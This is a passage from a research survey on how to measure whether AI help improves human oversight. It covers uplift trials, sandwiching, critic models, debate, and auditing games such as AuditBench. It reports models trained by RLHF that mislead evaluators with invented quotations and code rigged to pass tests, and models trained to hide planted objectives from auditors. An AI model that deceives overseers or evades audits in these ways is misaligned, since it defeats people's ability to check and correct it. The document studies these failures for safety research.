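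Withholding tasks can alone make a trial greatly underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 21.5%, but if she submits only the seven, the trial will measure 5%. One of METR's developers admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

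METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound. It also concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much more. This seems right, but the argument assumes that people can tell which tasks AI will help with, and the developers in the first trial were badly wrong about their average gain.

A reanalysis of the public data gives the assumption some support. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. So the forecasts were somewhat informative, although TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference, and didn't estimate the uncertainty. TFD also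 made a rough adjustment that treats half the tasks and developers as missing and assumes they resemble those with the largest gains, which raises the figure to about 20%. TFD deliberately leaned towards high numbers and doesn't offer this as a best guess.

An audit trial would probably suffer from the same problem. Auditors who now depend on AI to read long logs would be reluctant to read them by hand, and would keep the audits with the longest logs out of the trial. The trial would then measure the effect of AI on the audits where AI helps least. METR has considered shorter and better-paid experiments, assigned tasks, and greater use of surveys and activity records. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes replacing the no-AI group with estimates of how long people would take without AI.

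### How many auditors a trial needs

Suppose unaided auditors find 40% of planted flaws, and a safety team wants to know whether AI raises this to 50%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large (80% power) at the usual 5% significance threshold. The number of independent audits it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the power. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so call it 390.

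The audits are independent only if 390 different people in each group do one audit apiece. If each person does 20, a good auditor will do well on most of them and a poor one badly, so the twentieth audit by the same person reveals less than the first audit by someone new. With a correlation of 0.2 between audits by the same person, and randomization by person, the requirement grows by a factor of

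1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8

The trial would therefore need about 1,870 audits per group, which would take 94 people per group, or 188 in total. At one day per audit, they would spend 3,760 working days, or about 15 years of one person's time.

Having each person do more audits hardly helps. At this correlation, 20 audits by one auditor give about as much information as four independent ones, and no number of audits by the same auditor can give more than five would. Randomizing by task helps much more, because it compares each auditor's work with AI to her own work without it. If AI helps everyone about equally and one audit doesn't affect the next, the team needs only about 312 audits per group, which 32 people could do. But all 32 must agree to do half their audits without AI, which METR's developers increasingly refused to do. Randomizing by person would stop participants from choosing tasks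 with the random assignment in mind, but METR expects that even more people would refuse, since anyone who joined might have to give up AI for the entire study.

Few organisations have 188 people who audit AI models. A more realistic trial would randomly assign each of 40 auditors to work with or without the tool and have each do 20 audits. It could reliably detect a rise in the detection rate from 40% to about 61%, but would usually miss one from 40% to 50%. If such a trial finds no significant effect, the tool probably doesn't greatly improve the detection rate, but it could still help or harm moderately, since a moderate fall would be just as hard to detect as a moderate rise.

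If all the auditors examine the same 20 flawed models, adding more auditors will make the estimate of AI's effect on those models more precise, but it won't show whether AI helps with other flaws. A small field would do better to have several organisations run the same protocol, each with its own auditors and flawed models, and pool the results.

### Trouble in practice

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues held 16 interviews with people who run these trials. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which six concerned biology and seven dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial with 110 people split into two equal groups can detect an effect of about half a standard deviation, roughly the average benefit that Vaccaro and colleagues found for people with AI over people alone. Smaller effects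 would usually go undetected at that size, and half of the studies were that size or smaller.

Following the trial guidelines would take far more participants. They suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and, for new claims about AI, replacing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 with 0.005, because early studies set precedents in a young field. By the standard formula, a trial that follows both suggestions needs roughly 330 to 590 people. Testing whether AI helps novices more than experts takes about four times as many. For the imaginary audit trial, the stricter threshold would raise the number of auditors from 188 to about 316. These standards make sense for a claim that will guide regulators, but a safety team that followed them exactly would probably never run a trial. Nobody has yet shown, either, that studies that follow the guidelines are more reliable.

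Several of the experts' complaints apply to safety work. Participants in the control group can open a chatbot more easily than those in a drug trial can get the drug. Some researchers therefore hand out restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty after the study so that participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay. The AI can also change during the trial. One expert working on a cybersecurity study found that what was nominally the same model had started refusing requests it used to accept, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Researchers also can't rerun a trial on a new model as easily as they can rerun a benchmark.

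The experts also had trouble recruiting the right participants. One wanted to study lawyers but could only afford law students. A safety team might similarly test an audit tool on graduate students, who would probably gain more from it than veteran auditors if they start out less skilled. Commercial or security reasons will probably keep three of the 16 studies from ever being published, and company reports often leave out basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week. One suggestion is to choose at random which teams get a tool first and compare them with the teams still waiting. This would suit AI companies well because they often release internal tools in stages anyway.

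Even a well-run trial can mislead if researchers record the outcome too generously. In 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory biology tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet, and overall success rates didn't differ significantly. In the AI group, 56 people appeared to have chosen the right materials at an early step, but only 12 completed the task, so lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested a mix of right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56), and bad advice from the AI explained more of the failures than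 had first appeared.

The same mistake could easily occur in an audit trial. If an auditor lists 20 suspicions and one of them is the planted flaw, a generous grader will record a success, even though the auditor might have investigated the other 19 first and run out of time. It would be safer to score the auditor's final answer about which flaw is real.

### The nearest trials to safety research

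METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, comes closest to what alignment researchers do. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and many alignment experiments depend on it.) Each participant was randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

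Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so people had much less reason to refuse, and they couldn't withhold tasks because the task was assigned. But without a no-AI group, the pilot can't estimate how much either model improves on working unaided. It also measured success by how fast a script runs, which a computer can check in minutes. Whether a model is hiding something is much harder to score, and a speedup on the script may not carry over to that kind of work.

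In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave ChatGPT and some training to a random selection of 573 consultants. The consultants then attempted data-science tasks that were outside their expertise and that ChatGPT couldn't solve alone. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than the control group on all three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. Afterwards, they were no better at answering technical questions without it, as far as the researchers could tell. Auditors who take on unfamiliar work with AI may likewise produce better reports without getting better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

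## Experiments on people who check AI output with AI help

Researchers can measure how well people notice an AI's mistakes by asking them to judge output for which the researchers already know the right answer. In most such experiments, a person judges an answer, an argument or a program, often with another AI's help, and the researchers compare each verdict with the correct one. AI researchers call the underlying problem scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that are better than their supervisors at much of the task.

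### Sandwiching

Safety researchers worry most about AI that outperforms every human expert, but nobody could mark such an AI's answers in an experiment. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a substitute called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task where a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the result at the end. If a method works for the non-experts, it might also work for experts supervising a model that knows more than they do.

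Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. They used answer keys instead of experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One task was to answer specialised exam questions. In the other, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, which would take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Five people did each task, answering 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

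| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best result) | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Group vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

With the model's help, people scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. They closed 55% of the gap to the experts on the exam questions and 63% on the stories. They used sensible tactics, such as asking the model for a quotation from the story to check its claims, or restarting the chat to ask about each possible answer separately.

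Two features of the design limit what these results show. One person in each group did far better than the others without help (84% and 89%), and better than the model, so the researchers left both out. This keeps the model's ability between that of the participants and that of experts, as sandwiching requires, but it also removes the people who had least to gain from the model's help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, so they could see which tactics worked, but people who supervise a model on unsolved problems don't get that feedback.

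### Critics that look for bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested a more specialised helper, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. To get errors they knew about, the researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also tried to choose bugs that an existing critic model missed at least one time in three. People who didn't know who had written each critique then rated it for thoroughness, false claims and whether it mentioned the planted bug. The method is still current, although the models are long out of date.

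Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. But the models reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, so a critic can raise its detection rate by reporting more problems.

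In the combined teams, the reviewer started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete, edit or add comments. These teams were more thorough than people alone but no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. Their rate of false and trivial complaints was between that of people alone and that of CriticGPT alone. The reviewers therefore helped mostly by removing bad complaints, which is valuable if someone has to investigate every one.

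Another of OpenAI's results is harder to interpret. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference must come from real errors that the first rater missed. However, the 24% figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, and there was no answer key, so some reviewers may have believed a convincing critique of a good answer.

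AI reviewers of scientific papers show a similar trade-off. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists graded reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. The best human reviewer's points were correct 92.3% of the time. Three AI reviewers were 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate but raised more significant issues, and they did at least as well as the lowest-rated human reviewer on every measure.

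### Debate

A critic gives a person one view of an answer. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Debate should help if exposing a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong.

In the main experiments of 2023 and 2024, judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges in these years were less accurate with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two results from 2024 that seem to conflict. Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong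 models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found that debate didn't consistently beat answering directly when the debaters had no private information. Whether the debaters have private information matters for audits, because an auditor can often open the same logs as the AI and needs help understanding them rather than access to them.

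Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 507 people. Participants judged claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and the researchers arranged for about half to begin with a false belief. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single consultant.

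This is weaker evidence for debate over consultancy than it appears. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, below chance on a two-way choice, so it had more room to improve. After the intervention, the two groups were about nine points apart. They had roughly 90 and 80 people, so the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. Still, people corrected themselves after reading a debate, and combining their votes helped further. Groups whose votes were weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate added nothing.

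Debate may help some people more than others. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, accuracy improved by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% among sceptics. Using weaker models as judges instead of people is even riskier. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

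### Training a model on human approval

In all these experiments, the model stays fixed while people check its output. In practice, developers also train models on people's verdicts, which could teach a model to exploit the checkers' weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues did this with small models on two tasks. For the first, they used two different rating models to train a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. For the second, writing programs, they used a simpler stand-in for human approval. They rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests,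 because they had noticed that people checked code with a few easy tests.

The researchers measured approval and correctness on the same outputs, before and after training the model. They checked correctness against an answer key or a full set of tests. To measure approval, they had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge outputs without knowing which version of the model had produced them. The judges had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Approval rose after training but correctness barely changed, whereas both should have risen if the model had become better at the task.

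| | Stories, general rating model | Stories, task-specific rating model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts by evaluators | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

For the last row, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. They also ruled out laziness, because evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nor was the increase due to a few unusually gullible evaluators, since between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model's training than before. When the researchers trained a model on correctness instead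 of approval, correctness improved and the model misled people far less, so the problem came from rewarding approval rather than from the training procedure itself.

The trained models misled people by supporting wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and by making more consistent arguments for them. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3% (guessing scores 50%) on a model deliberately trained to write bad code, but did little better than guessing on the models that had misled people. Success at finding planted misbehaviour may therefore be weak evidence that a detector can find misbehaviour that arises by accident.

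### A dispute about the training

The study became a standard example of ordinary training producing a misleading model, but that use of it is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The rating model never saw the stories. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and was rewarded largely for sounding right. When the critics repeated the training, their model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

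Chandna and colleagues then retrained with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the predicted ratings rose too. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the ratings rose. The original effect seems fragile, at least in the one set-up they tested. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues reply that Wen's paper never mentions these choices and that a developer would treat them as bugs.

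The critics seem right that the study can't show how often normal training makes models misleading. But they didn't repeat the human experiment, and its results don't depend on why the model became persuasive. People who were trying hard and were paid for accuracy accepted many more wrong answers from one version of a model than from another, and a team that tracked only approval would have recorded that as progress.

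### When the pair does worse than the AI alone

Suppose a person judges 70% of cases correctly, an AI judges 85% correctly, and the person using the AI judges 80% correctly. The AI's help raises the person's accuracy by ten percentage points, but the pair is still five points less accurate than the AI alone. The pair therefore doesn't show what researchers call complementarity, which means doing better together than either member does alone.

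The reason lies in which of the AI's verdicts the person changes. In 100 cases, the AI is right 85 times and wrong 15 times. If the person corrects four of its errors but overrules nine of its right answers, the pair ends up with 80. To beat the AI, she has to rescue more wrong answers than she spoils right ones:

(1 − a) × c > a × s

where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that she corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that she spoils. If she spoils only 5% of right answers, she must correct more than 28% of the errors of an AI that is 85% accurate. With an AI that is 95% accurate, she must correct more than 95% of them. The same reviewer can therefore improve on this year's model and make next year's worse.

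In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. When people were better than the AI, people working with the AI beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

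The type of task mattered too. Pairs fell short by 0.27 on decisions, such as choosing between two diagnoses. On creating text or images, they had an estimated gain of 0.19, but the margin of error included zero. Most oversight consists of decisions. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person saw the AI's suggestion and made the final choice. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. In their 2026 update, they found better results where people and AI divided the work, but they present this as a hypothesis to test because those experiments may differ in other ways.

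### Help that people rely on too much

Over-reliance means people do worse with help than without it when the AI is wrong. Measuring it requires an answer key and a separate score for the cases the AI got wrong, since an overall average can hide it.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers for factual errors. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, which may slightly inflate the result, but a range of cutoffs gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

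They then tried nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences. Showing people the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3% without help to 86% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). With this help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy, better than people or the AI alone. Showing two AI arguments in a short debate made no significant difference whether the AI was right or wrong, perhaps because people ignored the debate.

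In a later round, the pool of participants had more practice and scored 82.7% without help. The quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. A safety team that measures uplift in its first month with a tool should therefore measure it again once people are used to the work.

The form of help also mattered in other recent experiments. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing an AI's two most likely answers improved people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that it is hard to help people check a model they know is usually right. But AI help doesn't always fall short. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant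 for reviewing court cases that plaintiffs stand to win because the other side hasn't responded. The assistant alone did better than unaided reviewers, and people using it did better still. They rejected more invalid cases than unaided reviewers did, without rejecting many more valid ones.

### Why one score isn't enough

Accuracy by itself can favour the worse reviewer. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs contain a serious error. A reviewer who approves everything is 90% accurate but finds none of the errors. Another who flags 20 outputs and catches eight of the errors is only 86% accurate, because she also raises 12 false alarms and misses two errors. Counting only the errors found would give a perfect score to a program that answers "unsafe" every time, so a study has to report missed errors and false alarms together.

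Confidence matters because other people act on it. In the sandwiching experiment, help on the exam questions raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% and their accuracy from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When the group vote was as confident as the scale allowed (99%), it was right only 81% of the time. Confidence still carries some information. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, judgements were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when the judge was at least 85% confident, but only 27.6% of judgements met that threshold. Training can also make confidence less reliable. After RLHF, Wen's evaluators accepted more wrong answers to story questions with complete confidence.

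### From short tasks to long research

In these experiments, participants judge a single item within minutes, or within an hour for the code reviews. Someone checking a month of AI research must first decide which of several thousand files to open. An error may lie in how two experiments fit together, or in a test that nobody ran, and there is no answer key. Many participants are also crowdworkers. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did, so the results might understate what experts would gain.

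*Tampered ML* (2026) comes closer to research, though its judges were AI models, not people. They chose the sounder of two proposals for a machine-learning experiment, which were identical except for a flaw planted in one. Leading models missed many of the flaws and favoured detailed, conventional proposals, even when the flaw was in the detailed or conventional parts. The paper treats its accuracy figures as optimistic because a real proposal can have several interacting weaknesses and doesn't come with a sound copy for comparison.

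Breaking research into short questions would make it more like the tasks in these experiments. But as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out, current methods assume that one person can judge the answer to each question correctly, and experts may disagree about a question such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a real one. Nobody knows how often the answers to the short questions are easier to judge than the research as a whole.

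The final goal of catching more errors is to train better models. McAleese and colleagues note that the ideal test of a critic would train one model with its help and another without, then compare the two. They considered this too expensive and assumed that better reviews would produce better models, but acknowledged that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. Evidence from real use could settle some of these questions, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

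## Audits of models with planted flaws

An auditor has to find out whether and how a model misbehaves, without a specific answer to check. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws to score an audit against, so researchers make models with known flaws. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The first team can then count how often auditors succeed and compare those who have a particular tool with those who don't.

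*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies. This suggests that outside auditors need more access than ordinary customers have, but only one team had such limited access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others.

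### Replacing the auditors with agents

Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, and there are too few experts to keep forming new teams. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, therefore uses AI agents as the auditors, because they can start each game afresh any number of times.

A single agent solved the Marks game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Another agent, built to search widely, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the behaviours the agents missed included deliberately poor research work and programs rigged to pass their tests, which are among the more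 dangerous ones.

Anthropic had also used the Marks game while developing the first agent, so that agent's success rate on the game may be too high. The agents sometimes failed in ways that a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool may help an agent but not a human auditor, or the reverse.

### How AuditBench works

One game with one flaw reveals little about auditing in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 flawed models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The models cover 14 behaviours, some obvious and some subtle. One model flatters every user. Another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic employees but treats everyone else normally.

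Each behaviour appears in four versions, because the researchers planted it in two ways and then trained the model to hide it in two ways. They planted it by training the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it (plus 3,000 ordinary ones) or on 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before the concealment training, the conversation-trained models confessed to their behaviour on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained models on about 51%. The milder concealment training showed the models examples of not confessing. The stronger kind, KTO, also penalised examples of confessing, and it cut the rates to about 1% and 2% respectively.

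The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target model, and in most set-ups it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it must narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. A second AI model, given the right answer, judges whether any guess describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

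The study therefore estimates only how much a tool changes the chance that this agent, within this budget, names the planted behaviour in one of ten guesses. But it measures this effect directly, on known flaws, with far more repetitions than would be feasible in any trial with people.

### Which tools helped

| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
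| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text, such as the first line of an internal memo. Prefilling forces the target to begin its answer with chosen words. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the batch versions, another AI model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent gets all the results at once.

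User sampling, in which the target writes the user's part of the conversation, exposed the model that favours Anthropic's staff. The target invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the target treated people from different companies and saw the favouritism. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two versions with milder concealment training and in 14 of 16 on the other, but it rarely found it by chatting alone.

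The best tool's uplift is 22.5 percentage points, but it comes almost entirely from the document-trained models. On those models, text completion in batches succeeded in 86.6% of runs against the milder concealment training and 82.6% against the stronger. Since all four groups have 14 models, the average for the conversation-trained half must be about 31%. Much of the uplift may arise because the tool asks a model to continue documents, and the researchers planted the flaw in these models by training them on documents.

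The hardest group was the conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and the best did only 2.1 points better. Each tool had 224 runs on this group, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about eight points between two tools. The ranking of the tools here therefore means little, but the results rule out a gain anywhere near 22 points.

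On average, five tools that read or alter the target's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder concealment training. They lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger training.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They ran each tool on the flawed models and had an AI classifier judge whether the output would point an auditor towards the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found three causes.

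When the agent had text completion without batches, it never used the tool in two thirds of runs. With this plain version, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on document-trained models whose behaviour the batch version reliably exposed. Both versions exploit the same weakness in the target, but the plain version depends on the agent to think of good prompts and keep trying them.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models under honesty steering, which adds a signal to the target's internal activity meant to make it more truthful, often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent wasted its budget on false leads. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target themselves only about a third as often as agents without the summaries. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as a desire for self-preservation, which no one had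 planted.

The agent didn't always reach the right hypothesis, even when it had good evidence. For a model that rigs programs to pass their tests, one tool showed internal activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests. That is a strong hint to someone who knows the answer, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The Petri summaries of another model described how it grew more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

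The gap is a good reason not to judge an auditing tool by its output alone. However, a tool can also do badly in AuditBench because it was poorly built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a test of a rebuilt honesty-steering tool on AuditBench's document-trained models. Agents with the new tool found 83–91% of the behaviours, compared with 35–39% with the original tool and 42–44% with no steering. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is now well behind the best models.

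### Petri as an auditing tool

Petri scored poorly because few of the planted behaviours would show up in the situations it was set to create. A Petri audit starts from a short written instruction, called a seed, which tells the auditor model what sort of situation to create. A judge model then scores the conversation. AuditBench used the first version of Petri with its 106 standard seeds, many of which give the target a chance to commit serious sabotage.

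The average also obscures how the effect of the Petri summaries varied by flaw. The agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, it identified the flaw in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 without them. A team that ran audits both with and without the summaries would probably find more flaws than a team that ran only one kind.

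Developers now use Petri on models with no planted flaws. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), evaluators ran 20 audits in each of 16 scenarios, or 320 per model. They threw out any in which the target seemed to realise it was in a test, the set-up was invalid, or the conversation never reached the point of decision. They then counted how many of the remaining audits contained a clear violation or an attempt at one. They caution that the scores don't establish that a model would do the same in real use. Nor do the scores reveal how much Petri misses. (Some researchers also let AI agents optimize their methods against Petri scores, which puts further strain on the proxy.)

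Petri's auditor has to invent a whole environment, which can be so contrived that the target recognises it as a test. Petri 2.0 is more realistic, and *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes another remedy, in which the audit continues a real coding session from partway through.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these detection rates are for deliberately planted flaws. Such flaws could be unrealistically easy to find, because brief training on a single behaviour tends to leave a concentrated trace in a model, while a flaw that develops over months of ordinary training may not.

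In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour affects how well tools can read it from a model's internal activity. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The method still made a large difference to how well the tools could read the quirk. It was often harder to read when it was worked into a stage of the model's original training, which was the most realistic method, or when a clean model was trained on a flawed model's outputs.

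Crude planting can also make a flaw harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that some planting methods damage a model's general abilities, to the point where it repeats itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 of the models from the Lottery study, those that kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with one of the tools (a correlation of 0.76). Tools plausibly do better on planted flaws than they would on natural ones, but not in every case, and nobody knows how large the difference is.

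Mistakes in planting flaws can also be hard to spot. After the first round of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts and found that the target model had written a made-up user reply after its answer in a fifth of them. Almost all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger concealment training, and the cause was a bug in their training data. The researchers fixed it, retrained the models and repeated every experiment.

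### Ten guesses and no innocent models

AuditBench gives the agent credit for a run if any of its up to ten guesses is right. With the best tool, the agent succeeds in 58% of runs, but if it makes ten guesses each time and at most one is right, only about 6% of its guesses are correct. Some of the others may describe real oddities that Llama had from the start. The agent's instructions encourage wrong guesses, since they tell it to keep doubtful candidates and to aim for close to the maximum number.

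The agent is also told that the target definitely has a planted behaviour, which is true of all 56 models. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Because the agent never has to decide whether a model is fine, AuditBench can't measure how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

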